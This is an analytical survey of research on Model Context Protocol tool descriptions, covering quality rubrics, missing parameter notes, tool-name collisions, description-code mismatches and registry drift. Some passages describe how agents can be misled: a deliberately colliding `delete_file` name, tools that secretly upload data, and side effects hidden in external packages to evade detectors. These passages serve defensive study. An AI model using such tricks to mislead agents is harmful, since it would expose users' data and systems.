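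The 97.1% figure is robust under this rubric. It means that almost every description in the sample lacked something that guides to good practice recommend, not that the tools are unusable or their descriptions wrong. For the narrower question of whether an agent can tell what a tool does, the relevant figure is 56%, which depends more on borderline scores.

### A taxonomy built from defects in the code

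Wang and colleagues did not start with a fixed scoring sheet. They extracted tool descriptions and the matching code from their 10,831 servers, and had GPT-4o mini look for problems in each pair. The method adapts card sorting, in which people write observations on cards and group similar ones. Here the model did most of the sorting:

1. The model compares a description with its code and lists the problems it finds.
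2. It measures how similar each problem is to the existing categories.
3. If the best match is close enough, the problem joins that category and the category's count goes up by one.
4. Otherwise, the model creates a new category with a name, a definition and examples.

The researchers then manually matched the resulting categories to quality criteria from software standards and documentation research. The final taxonomy has 18 categories in four dimensions.

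| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inconsistent behaviour, unclear boundaries, non-existent behaviour, undeclared behaviour, wrong parameter type, wrong parameter meaning |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names, confusing functional description, no trigger conditions, confusing trigger conditions |
| Information completeness | No parameter description, no parameter type, no description of return values, missing side effects |
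| Conciseness | Repeated functional description, irrelevant details, too many technical terms, useless qualifiers |

Missing information appears under two of these dimensions. Under completeness, Wang and colleagues counted 1,285 cases with no description of a parameter, 14 with no parameter type and 3,093 with no description of the return value. Under functionality, they counted 2,972 cases with no trigger conditions, meaning the description didn't explain when an agent should call the tool. Another 1,583 had confusing trigger conditions.

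A missing description of the return value matters most when an agent has to use the result in its next step. If a search tool returns a list of document IDs instead of the documents, the agent needs to know that it must make another call. The rubric of Hasan and colleagues does not score return data separately. It treats return data as part of purpose, and a description can earn a 3 without any details of the output. Their study therefore has no percentage to compare with the 3,093 cases.

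The two approaches also reward different styles of writing. The six-component rubric favours longer descriptions and gives a 5 on length to those with four or more substantial sentences. Wang and colleagues treat excess text as a defect and flagged 2,904 tools for irrelevant details. Adding a paragraph of general advice might therefore raise a description's score on the rubric but count as a defect under Wang and colleagues' approach.

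Wang and colleagues left some criteria from the literature out of the taxonomy. They excluded clarity because they reasoned that descriptions mainly state what a tool does and don't need words such as "maybe". They excluded readability because they considered it more relevant to people than to models. As a result, the taxonomy has no category for general vagueness, although it does include confusing functions and triggers.

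The counts also depend on the similarity threshold in step 3. With a higher threshold, fewer defects would join existing categories, and the model would create more, smaller ones. A second survey using the same steps might also divide the same defects differently.

### Counting parameters without notes

Checking whether a parameter has any description in the schema is simpler, and an ordinary program can do it without a language model. *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers* (Li, 2026), published in July 2026, reports the results of such a check. Li is an engineer who connects MCP servers to a commercial AI agent. The program, mcpgrade, applies 24 fixed rules, one of which flags every parameter that has no description.

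The server for Firecrawl, a service that extracts data from websites, had the worst result, with 132 parameters without descriptions across 26 tools, or about five per tool. An agent received only a name and type for parameters such as `formats` and `jsonOptions`. A server for the task manager Todoist had 110 parameters without descriptions, and the servers for the database products MongoDB and Airtable had 66 each.

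Li attributes the problem mainly to automatic schema generation. Developers define each parameter's type in code, and a library turns the definitions into a schema. The library can include explanatory notes only if the developer writes them. This would explain why servers with valid, well-structured schemas can still have dozens of unexplained parameters.

Fifteen of the 36 servers received an A, and 11 received a D or an F. An old, unmaintained Slack server received an A because its original author had described every tool and parameter by hand. Another server, Context7, moved from a C to a perfect score after a new version added the missing descriptions.

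This is one practitioner's test of popular servers, and the letter grades depend on the rules Li chose. Li does not give the total number of parameters, so the counts cannot be converted to a percentage. But the basic check is easy to repeat, because anyone can see whether a schema contains a note for a parameter.

The rule does not assess whether a note is useful, so a parameter called `url` with the note "The URL" would pass. It also misses explanations outside the schema notes. If an author explains every parameter in the main description and leaves the schema notes blank, the program will flag every parameter.

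### Why the figures for parameters differ

The three surveys measured different things under similar names.

| Survey | What counts as a failure | Do schema notes count? | Who or what judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | A mean score below 3 for parameter explanation | No | Three models with a rubric | 84.3% of 856 tools |
| Wang and colleagues | No description of a parameter | Probably | One model that compares text with code | 1,285 cases among 10,831 servers |
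| Li | No note in the schema | Yes, and only these count | A fixed rule | 374 parameters on the four servers named above |

The unit of counting does not explain the gap between the first two results. If the 1,285 cases are separate servers, they make up 11.9% of the sample. If they are tools, they make up only about 1.4% of roughly 90,000 tools, assuming the 10,831 servers average 8.3 tools each, as in the smaller study.

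The denominator also explains little of the gap between 11.9% and 84.3%. Wang and colleagues list 2,436 of their servers as "Invalid" in a breakdown by programming language. If those servers yielded no usable tools, excluding them leaves 8,395 servers and raises the share from 11.9% to only 15.3%.

The threshold for failure probably accounts for more of the difference. In the taxonomy, "no description" means the explanation is absent. Under the rubric, a description also fails if it lists its parameters without a meaningful explanation. Wang and colleagues put some other parameter problems, such as wrong types and wrong meanings, in separate categories. The four parameter categories together contain 4,951 cases. Even if each case came from a different server, they would cover only 59% of the 8,395 servers.

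How each study treats schema notes could account for much of the rest. Suppose the description in the weather example says only that the tool gets the weather for a location, while the schema explains that the location can be a city name or zip code. The parameter explanation scores 1 under Hasan and colleagues' rubric. Li's program would pass it. The model Wang and colleagues used probably would too, because the code it read often includes the parameter notes. Li's many A grades suggest that good schema notes are common, at least on popular servers.

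The rubric required three models to score every tool on its parameters, so they could not overlook the subject. In the card sorting, GPT-4o mini was asked more openly to find whatever problems it could in a description and its code. A model given that task may report a serious contradiction but fail to mention a missing note. If the published counts come from the card sorting, 1,285 is probably an underestimate.

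As with parameters, the rubric gives a much higher figure than the larger survey for problems with advice about when to use a tool. Under the rubric, this advice was inadequate in 89.3% of tools. In the larger survey, the 2,972 cases with no trigger conditions would be at most 27.4% of servers, or 42.1% with the confusing cases included.

The samples also differ in date and origin. Wang and colleagues collected servers from public directories in March 2025, while the other study used the August 2025 versions of benchmark servers. No available data separate the effects of these differences from those of the scoring methods.

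Neither figure measures the share of parameters that agents receive with no explanation. A surveyor could estimate that share by checking the schema notes and the main description for each parameter in a random sample of tools. A program could flag the tools with missing notes, so a person or model would need to read only those tools' descriptions.

### Human checks on the scores

People helped design both rating systems, but neither study reports a human check of its prevalence figures. Two researchers read the 15 sources for Hasan and colleagues, and the components they found had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.92 (the number both found in a source divided by the number at least one found). This shows that the researchers agreed on what the sources recommended, not that the models later scored the tools correctly.

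Hasan and colleagues chose models over human annotators because models are the intended readers of tool descriptions. This is a reasonable argument for including models as judges, but a model's rating of a description doesn't show how well the model can use the tool. Both studies tested tool use in separate experiments with agents. Some of the scores also concern facts that a person could check, such as whether a description mentions a limit or explains a parameter.

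Wang and colleagues matched categories to quality criteria by hand and reviewed a random sample of the descriptions they had rewritten for their experiments. Neither step tests whether GPT-4o mini labelled the original descriptions correctly. Chen and colleagues' hand-check of security scanners showed that automated labels can be badly wrong.

If two people independently scored a random sample of flagged and unflagged tools, a surveyor could estimate the detection rate, which is the share of truly poor descriptions that the models flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of adequate descriptions that they flag by mistake. The corrected figure is then:

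true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the three judges caught every tool with poorly explained parameters but also flagged half of the adequate ones, perhaps because their explanations were in the schema. The observed 84.3% would then correspond to a true share of (0.843 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 69%. These error rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

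## Checking tool names for repetition and ambiguity

A tool's name can be clear or ambiguous depending on which other tools the agent has, so a surveyor cannot judge it from its definition alone. The name `search` is reasonable for a server's only search tool, but it becomes ambiguous when the user connects a second server with its own `search`.

Names also provide much of the information when descriptions are short. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of ten tokens, or roughly ten words, for non-empty tool descriptions collected from three MCP directories.

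### When two connected tools share a name

The model chooses a tool by returning its name, and the host uses that name to work out which server to call. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies name collisions as merge errors. Each server's list can be accurate and free of repeats, and the ambiguity appears only when the host combines the lists, so a survey that checks servers separately will miss it.

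According to Microsoft Research's talk *Tool-space Interference*, model providers' interfaces reject any request that contains two tools with the same name. This is inconvenient, but the user at least finds out about the problem.

A host can also call the wrong tool without warning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compared the tools that models chose with the tools that four hosts ran. One host, the coding assistant Cursor, added a server prefix to each tool name before showing it to the model, but ignored the prefix when making the call. If two servers offered `send_email`, Cursor always ran the one that came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. The order of the list came from the user's configuration file. Current versions of Cursor may behave differently.

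A name collision can be deliberate. *Closed-World Resolution* gives the example of a community server that offers `delete_file` when a more trusted server already has a tool of that name. A carelessly built host could then send the call to the wrong server. The paper also describes a milder error, in which the model calls the right tool but with arguments meant for a similar tool on another server.

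### How many names repeat

Repeated tool names are the most common defect in the survey by Wang and colleagues. They report 7,894 cases, which they equate with about 73% of their 10,831 servers, and suggest that many developers name tools after generic internal functions, such as `read_file` and `get_data`.

It is not clear exactly what the paper counted. It defines the defect as tools with "identical or semantically overlapping identifiers", so `read_file` and `load_file` might count as a repeat, but it gives no rule for how much overlap is enough. In the card-sorting procedure, GPT-4o mini receives one description and its code at a time, so it can't find a match on another server. The count may come from a separate step that the paper doesn't describe, or from the model labeling names as too generic.

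The 73% figure is correct only if each case is a different server. If the cases are tools, they make up about 9% of the roughly 90,000 tools implied by the earlier estimate of 8.3 per server.

Microsoft Research counted exact collisions between tool names in a 2025 blog post, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, added popular ones from Docker's MCP catalogue by hand, and launched them all. After removing servers that failed to start, offered nothing or duplicated another server's features, they had 1,470 servers with 12,643 tools. Of these tools, 775 (about 6%) shared a name with another tool.

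| Tool name | Servers with a tool of this name |
|---|---:|
| `search` | 32 |
| `get_user`, `execute_query` | 11 each |
| `list_tables` | 10 |
| `update_task`, `generate_image`, `send_message` | 9 each |
| `execute_command`, `list_tasks`, `search_files` | 8 each |

These ten names account for only 115 of the 775 tools. The rest share less common names, so banning a short list of generic words would leave most collisions in place.

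The two surveys differ in more than their matching rules. Microsoft Research removed duplicate servers, which lowers the number of collisions. Sample size also matters, because each added server may repeat a name already in the sample. The share of repeated names therefore rises as a survey grows, even if developers' habits stay the same, so both percentages depend partly on how the surveys were done.

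For a user, the more relevant figure is the chance that the servers on one host collide. The Microsoft counts give a rough upper limit. The ten names in the table create 843 pairs of servers with a name in common. The other 660 tools could add at most 2,310 pairs, which would happen if each of their names appeared eight times. That makes at most 3,153 of the 1,079,715 possible pairs of servers. Ten servers form 45 pairs, so for ten servers chosen at random, the chance of any collision is at most about:

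45 × 3,153 / 1,079,715 ≈ 0.13

In practice, people choose servers for related work, so someone who connects two database servers is much more likely to end up with two tools called `execute_query` than this calculation suggests.

### Large catalogues and overlapping functions

Microsoft Research uses the term "tool-space interference" for a wider problem: tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when it has them all. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens or fail the task. For example, an agent with a web browser, a command line and GitHub's MCP server has three ways to work on the same project. If it switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one.

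Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools in a request and suggested using fewer than 20. A user who connected any two of those eleven servers would have exceeded the limit.

Tools with different names can also have overlapping functions. Microsoft Research lists 23 names related to web search, including `web_search`, `search_google` and `duckduckgo_web_search`. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives a similar example of 18 tools that send email through Gmail, with names such as `gmail_send`, `send_via_gmail` and `send_gmail_message`.

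Tang and colleagues extracted 1.3 million tools from the code of public servers and used language models and text similarity to sort them by function. Of the 953,172 tools they could categorize, 98.5% had at least one other tool in the same category, and 74.1% had at least 20. These figures probably overstate how many tools are true substitutes, since only 85% of the pairs in a checked sample did comparable jobs. Even so, functional overlap appears far more common than exact repetition of names.

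### Why names repeat when full texts do not

Afsar compared each tool's name together with its full description and found no near-duplicates on different servers in a random sample. This is consistent with these findings, because two developers can easily choose the same generic name and then describe different functions.

If one server described `search` as "Search the company wiki for pages" and another as "Search for flights by date and airport", an exact comparison of names would count a collision. In Afsar's comparison, the shared word would add little to the similarity score, because the method gives common words less weight. If `search` were as common in Afsar's sample as in Microsoft's, about four of the 195 working servers would have a tool with that name, but their full texts could all be dissimilar.

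A model can read both descriptions and use the differences in wording to choose the right tool, but those differences don't help a host that looks up tools by name alone, as Cursor did.

Tools with different descriptions may still share copied code. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of MCP repositories by different developers using two scores, one for shared vocabulary and one for long stretches of similar code. They then read 20 pairs from the highest range of each score and judged 12 of the vocabulary pairs and 17 of the code pairs to be true copies.

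The 60% and 85% rates apply only to pairs in the highest similarity ranges, which held 758 and 517 of about 29 million pairs. The results show that some code spreads between developers, but not that most repositories are copies. A survey of names would miss a copy whose tools had new names.

### Naming rules and spelling variants

The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Names are case-sensitive. The protocol's earlier proposal, *specify format for tool names*, also allowed slashes and limited names to 64 characters; the limit is now 128.

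These rules do not set a common style. The specification's own examples of valid names are `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, which differ in capitalisation, separators and word order. One server could offer both `getUser` and `get_user` without breaking any rule. Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation* documents that the official Python toolkit can check a name's format and return warnings. This check would still accept an uninformative name such as `do_action`.

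Spelling variants make repeated names harder to count. Microsoft's web-search list includes `websearch`, `web_search`, `search-web` and `search_web`, which an exact comparison counts as four different names. Removing the separators reduces them to two, and also ignoring word order reduces them to one.

Looser matching also creates false matches. For example, a rule that ignored word order would count the invented names `convert_pdf_to_html` and `convert_html_to_pdf` as one name, although they describe opposite conversions. A surveyor can show the effect of such choices by reporting separate counts for exact matches, matches after ignoring capitalization and separators, and any names judged similar in meaning.

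### How hosts add server prefixes

MCP doesn't require a common way to tell apart tools from different servers, so each host has its own. The specification recommends a strategy such as prefixing each tool name with a server identifier. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself as that identifier, because two servers can report the same name.

In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the tool `list_issues` on a server called `github` becomes `mcp__github__list_issues`. Users can put these names in permission rules, and `mcp__github__*` covers every tool on that server. According to *MCP Tool Naming*, a web page of tips for developers, Copilot's command-line program and the code editor VS Code use a slash instead, as in `ado/wit_get_work_item`. Instructions written for one host can fail on another because the tool has a different name there.

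Prefixes can also make names too long. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that OpenAI's interface rejected a 66-character name for exceeding its 64-character limit. Another user points out that the interface does not accept dots, so it would reject the specification's own example, `admin.tools.list`. Developers of the website software Drupal had the same length problem with their own tools, and one proposed fix is to cut their internal limit from 64 characters to about 50 to leave room for the host's prefix.

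A prefix such as `github` prevents exact collisions between tool names only if the host uses it both to list tools and to call them. It also gives the model some context by narrowing down what `search` might cover. It helps much less when two servers do the same job, because the model still has to choose between, say, two web search tools.

Surveyors who query servers directly see tool names before any host has changed them. Their counts of name collisions measure how often hosts need to tell tools apart, but not how often hosts fail to do so. Wang and colleagues' experiments with agents don't measure these failures either, because Wang and colleagues replaced every tool name with a random identifier to avoid conflicts.

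### Verbs as clues to side effects

Many tool names start with a verb, which is often the agent's first clue to what a call will change. Some common verbs, however, only partly describe the call's effect.

| Verb | Likely effect | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| `get`, `list`, `search` | Reads information | Whether the call costs money or marks an item as read |
| `create`, `add` | Makes something new | Whether it notifies anyone, and whether a repeat makes a second copy |
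| `update`, `set` | Changes something that exists | Whether it replaces the whole record, and whether the old version survives |
| `delete`, `remove` | Removes something | Whether anyone can restore it |
| `send` | Passes something to a recipient | Who receives it, and whether the tool saves a draft first |
| `run`, `execute`, `process` | Almost anything | Nearly every effect |

In Microsoft's list of the ten most repeated names, 69 of the 115 tools have names that suggest reading data, such as `search` and `get_user`. Another 19 are called `execute_query` or `execute_command`, and their effects depend mostly on what the agent passes to them. The MCP specification has a similar example, `execute_sql`, described as "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner". Unless the server or the database restricts the commands, this tool could count the rows in a table or delete the table.

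Adobe's *tool naming conventions* advises against bare names such as `run` and `process` and suggests alternatives such as `run_monthly_report` and `process_upload_queue`. The longer names identify what the tool works on, which should help an agent choose between tools. But they don't show everything the tool does. `run_monthly_report` might also email the report to the whole company, and `process_upload_queue` might delete the original files.

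The verb in a tool's name can also suggest the wrong level of risk. In an invented example, `get_next_order` removes the oldest order from a queue and returns it, while `delete_preview` closes an on-screen preview without changing the saved file. A host that judged risk by the verb would allow `get_next_order` without confirmation but ask the user to confirm `delete_preview`. If the agent lost its connection after calling `get_next_order`, the order could disappear before anyone handled it.

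Automated comparisons of tool names can miss differences between verbs. Tang and colleagues found that embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, separate topics better than actions. Embeddings place `create_issue` and `delete_issue` close together because both concern issues, the entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks. A survey that used embeddings to find repeated tools could count these two as near-duplicates, and a host that used them to search for tools could offer a deletion tool to an agent that needed to create something. Comparing the verbs separately would catch this case, but it would still miss destructive tools with harmless-sounding names.

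## Comparing descriptions with the code and with later versions

Researchers compare a tool's description with its code to find effects that the description leaves out, such as `get_next_order` removing an order from its queue. Their findings hold only for the versions they compared, because the code or the description may change later.

### A definition with seven subtypes

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues treat a tool as a description D and its code C. D includes the name and input schema, so it covers everything the model can see. On each side they look at the tool's functionality, written Φ, and its effects on its surroundings, written Ψ. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if:

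Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

A description does not match the code if the tool does a different job from the one described or has effects that the description does not disclose. Claiming too much or too little about the tool's functionality counts as a mismatch, but for effects only omissions count. For example, a warning that a tool may overwrite files is not a mismatch if the code never does so.

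Shi and colleagues divide these mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrate them with variations on a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Group | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
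| Misclaimed functionality | Functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Side effect | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | Side effect | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder before searching |
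| Data leakage | Side effect | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search query to a remote server |

The subtypes overlap. A tool that secretly searches cloud storage has to send the file name to the cloud provider, so it could also count as data leakage. The definition of resource overconsumption includes a symbol for the threshold on resource use but gives no value for it.

Unlike the other categories, ambiguous functionality covers descriptions that do not contradict the code. For example, "Process local files" accurately describes a tool that searches files, but it would also describe one that deletes them. The study's share of inconsistent tools therefore includes some whose descriptions are vague rather than false.

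### How the detector works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these mismatches in Python servers. It reads the code without running it.

1. The program looks for four common ways of registering a tool and extracts each tool's name, schema and description. If the author did not write a separate description, MCP's Python toolkit uses the function's docstring, a note that programmers often put at the top of a function.
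2. It starts from the function that handles the tool call and collects the other functions in the same project that this one uses, to a depth of three.
3. It lists any calls that could have outside effects, such as network requests and file deletions. Where possible it records their arguments, such as the web address that receives the data.
4. It gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks whether they are consistent.
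5. In a separate prompt, it gives the model the same material and asks whether they are inconsistent.
6. If both answers have the same label, including the subtype, the program accepts it. If they differ, a third prompt shows the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

The program uses both questions because a model's answer can depend on the question's wording. Suppose a weather tool also saves each city in the user's search history. A model asked to look for agreement may label this a minor detail, while one asked to look for conflict may label it hidden tracking. The third prompt instructs the model to read the code and description for itself before considering either explanation, and to ignore trivial differences.

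The depth limit in step 2 keeps the amount of code manageable. The paper gives call depths for 9,975 tools. About 63% of them needed only the first function, and another 21% needed one more level. The remaining 1,537 tools reached the limit, where 1,672 calls led to project functions that the program did not collect. These were 4.7% of all calls at the limit, but that averages about one per tool that reached it, and a single missed function could contain a deletion.

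### Precision and recall

To test the detector, Shi and colleagues drew 200 tools that it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers checked each tool, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses, so 197 of the 400 tools were truly inconsistent.

Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flags. The researchers also measured how each question performed alone.

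| Question to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Are the description and code consistent? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Are they inconsistent? | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| Both questions, with a third prompt if needed | 96.0% | 97.5% |

When a model was asked only whether a description and its code were consistent, it missed more than half of the mismatches. When it was asked only whether they were inconsistent, it found every mismatch but also raised 53 false alarms. Its answers to the two questions conflicted for 153 of the 400 tools.

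The choice of question would have greatly affected the survey's result. The question about inconsistency flagged 250 tools in the sample, including at least 50 that the full detector had passed. With the sample weighted to match the whole dataset, this question alone would flag at least a third of all tools with descriptions. The question about consistency would flag only about 5%, assuming it flagged none that the full detector passed.

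The 97.5% recall needs a similar correction. Half of the tools in the sample were ones the detector had flagged, compared with about 11% of the described tools in the full dataset, where it flagged 1,907 and passed 15,123. It wrongly passed five of the 200 tools in the sample that it had not flagged, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 378 in the full dataset. With 96% precision, about 1,831 of its alerts would be correct, so the recall is roughly:

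1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This estimate is based on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%, which puts recall between 68% and 92%. The people who checked the sample were also on the team that built the detector. If they could see its output, it may have biased their judgments toward agreeing with it.

For a second test, the researchers altered good pairs to make 280 inconsistent ones, 40 for each subtype. The detector found at least 38 of the 40 for every subtype except ambiguous functionality, where it found 26. These artificial cases were probably easier than real ones, because a language model produced three versions of each and a person chose the best.

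General security scanners found far fewer of the real mismatches than DCIChecker did. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. The comparison favours DCIChecker, since 192 of the 197 came from its own alerts, and the scanners also look for other kinds of problems. A clean result from one of these scanners is weak evidence that a description matches the code.

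### How common mismatches are

The full dataset has 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, so the detector could compare only the other 17,030 with their code. It found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of the total or 11.2% of those with a description. Adjusting for the false alarms and misses in the hand-checked sample would raise the share among described tools to about 13%.

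Descriptions were missing much more often than in Afsar's random sample, where almost every tool had a description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some Python developers publish tools without descriptions because they do not realise the toolkit takes them from docstrings. Afsar also tested only servers that started, which may have excluded some unfinished projects.

The detector assigned each inconsistent tool to one main subtype. The number of tools in each row follows from the published percentages.

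| Main problem | Tools | Share of inconsistent tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overclaimed functionality | 675 | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| Undeclared, misclaimed or ambiguous functionality | 759 | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| Undeclared side effects | 473 | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Total | 1,907 | 100.0% | 9.9% |

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe features they intend to add but have not yet written. Such a description can mislead an agent even if the tool causes no damage. For example, if a file-search tool lacks the cloud search mentioned in its description, an agent may tell the user that a file does not exist after searching only the local disk.

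About one tool in 40 had an undeclared side effect as its main problem. The share with any undeclared side effect could be higher, because a tool that also had a functional mismatch may be counted only under functionality. The count also excludes the 2,170 tools without descriptions, some of which probably change files or send data.

The detector's instructions also define state mutation more narrowly than the taxonomy does. They ask the model to look for lasting changes "when description implies read-only". If an `update_contact` tool also deletes the contact's old messages, the model might not count the deletion as an undeclared side effect, because the tool's description already suggests that it changes something. The model could still classify the deletion as undeclared functionality, or overlook it.

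Mismatches were concentrated in a minority of servers. At least one inconsistent tool was found on 775 servers (35%), and 183 servers, each with three or more, accounted for 1,150 of the 1,907 cases. If every server had the average of 8.7 tools and mismatches occurred independently, about 60% of servers would have at least one mismatch. The actual figure is lower partly because server sizes are uneven, but it also suggests that some authors make the same mistake repeatedly.

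Shi and colleagues found more direct evidence of such habits on servers with several inconsistent tools. About 66% of these tools belonged to their server's most common subtype. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because on a server with two inconsistent tools the most common subtype always covers at least half of them. Even so, someone who finds one false description on a server has good reason to check the rest.

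### Examples from real servers

The paper describes eight inconsistent tools that the researchers inspected by hand. The descriptions of two of them overstate their safeguards. A trading tool's description says that the user must approve each order, but the code submits orders immediately. A database tool's description says that it runs queries "safely", but the code accepts any command and saves the changes. An agent that relies on these descriptions might skip its own precautions.

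Two other tools could expose confidential information even though they complete their tasks. One is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. The other should only repeat a message back to the user, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings.

Some mismatches look like ordinary mistakes. One tool has a description for weather forecasts, but its code looks up currency exchange rates, perhaps because the author copied the text from another project. Another tool, for saving generated code, also makes the file executable. The author may have intended this as a convenience, since people often want to run code they have saved.

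Five of the eight tools have both a functional mismatch and an undeclared side effect. The researchers chose the eight as illustrations, so this proportion can't be generalized to the full dataset. But the overlap shows how a count that gives each tool one main subtype could miss side effects. The researchers inferred the likely harm from the code because they did not run the tools against live systems.

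### Counts from a larger survey

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to compare descriptions with code, but with different categories. Their most relevant counts are below, each with the subtype from Shi and colleagues that seems closest.

| Category in the larger survey | Cases | Closest subtype |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong parameter meaning | 3,449 | None |
| Unclear boundaries | 1,137 | Ambiguous functionality |
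| Undeclared behaviour | 931 | Undeclared functionality |
| Missing side effects | 773 | The three side-effect subtypes |
| Non-existent behaviour | 572 | Overclaimed functionality |
| Inconsistent behaviour | 72 | Misclaimed functionality |

The 773 cases of missing side effects are 7.1% of the sample if each case is a server, or about 0.9% of the estimated 90,000 tools if each case is a tool. The 0.9% is about a third of the 2.5% that Shi and colleagues found. Adding all the cases of undeclared behaviour would raise it to at most 1.9%.

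The two studies also differ on the most common direction of error. Wang and colleagues found 931 cases of behaviour missing from descriptions and 572 of behaviour missing from the code. In the other study, overclaimed functionality was the largest subtype.

Differences in method could explain both gaps. Wang and colleagues used one open-ended question to find problems, without arbitration. Shi and colleagues used a stronger model, showed it code from several connected functions and highlighted the calls most likely to have side effects. They also studied only Python servers. Their detector has measured error rates, so its figures are the better guide to how common mismatches are.

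The smaller study has no subtype for wrong parameter meanings, although they were the most common accuracy problem in the larger one. They can be dangerous in a tool that deletes or sends things. For example, a backup tool's description might give the unit of its `older_than` parameter as days when the code treats the value as hours. An agent that enters 30 to keep the last month's backups would delete every backup more than 30 hours old. The description would still disclose the deletion, so a survey of undeclared side effects could miss the error.

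### What a reading of the code can miss or exaggerate

Source code often shows that a tool contacts an outside service but not what the service does next. The code for PayPal's `create_invoice` could show which request the tool sends, but a reader would still need PayPal's documentation to know whether the customer gets an email. This problem affects many tools, as 3,606 of the 7,562 potentially sensitive calls that DCIChecker found were network calls.

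A tool's effects can also depend on its settings. A database tool may be harmless with a read-only account but able to delete every table with an administrator's account. The server often reads these settings from the user's computer at startup, so they do not appear in the repository.

DCIChecker does not read the code of external libraries either, and 43% of the calls at its depth limit led to them. An author who wanted to hide a side effect could put it in a separate package or have the server download instructions at run time. The measured error rates come from ordinary public servers, so they may not apply to servers whose authors try to avoid detection.

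Model judges can also overcount undeclared side effects. Many programs write log entries, keep temporary copies of results or read an access key from the computer's settings. A strict judge could count any of these, although most users would not expect a description to mention them. Only eight of the 200 flagged tools in the hand-checked sample were false alarms, but the paper does not report precision separately for side effects, so the estimate of 473 affected tools could have a different error rate from the survey as a whole.

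Running a tool in an isolated test environment would answer some of these questions. A tester could record which files the tool changes and which addresses it contacts, then compare the record with the description. But a test covers only the inputs and settings that the tester tries. For example, a short test on an empty disk would not reveal that a tool deletes old files when the disk is nearly full.

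### How often registry entries change

Wang and colleagues note that their method cannot show when a description has become outdated. Two later studies followed the official registry over time, but they tracked its short descriptions of servers, of up to 100 characters each, rather than the descriptions of individual tools.

In a census of 21,643 servers, Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 with more than one published version. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), Bharti instead compared 120 snapshots of the whole registry, taken over 89 days.

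| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 89 days ending on 28 July 2026 |
| Servers | 8,900 with more than one version | 19,099 |
| Changed their description | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Changed any tracked field | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Most of the gap between Kraishan's and Bharti's figures for description changes comes from the choice of servers. In Kraishan's study, 3,242 servers changed their description, which is 36.4% of those with several versions but 15% of the full census. Kraishan's data also cover almost a year, while Bharti's cover less than three months.

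Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. In Kraishan's study, at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared (the median time to the first change was zero days). Their developers may have been correcting mistakes they noticed after publication. Bharti's snapshots were from about two and a half hours to more than a day apart, so they could miss some of these early changes.

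Bharti also found that descriptions changed most often on new servers. Among servers that could be followed for ten weeks, the rate of description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. In a fixed group of servers, 3.3% of descriptions had changed after 30 days and 6.9% after 89 days.

Kraishan reports that 40.6% of servers with several versions had at least one "silent" change, meaning that the description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same. Most of these cases are less alarming than the term suggests, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description, even a corrected spelling mistake, and about 90% of the servers in this group had a rewritten description.

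A smaller group of 370 servers, or 4.2%, kept the same registry name but moved to a different internet host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an installed client gets no warning, and neither the client nor the registry can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The user could therefore be connected to different code under the same name.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's scan. This does not mean that the changes caused the security problems, since both may be more common on servers whose authors have no regular process for reviewing and releasing their work.

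### When to check a description again

Rechecking only the servers that change most often would save effort but miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and then checked which ones changed afterward. The top 5% included about a fifth of the existing servers that later changed their descriptions, but only 9% to 12% of all servers that did, because roughly half of those had joined the registry after the ranking.

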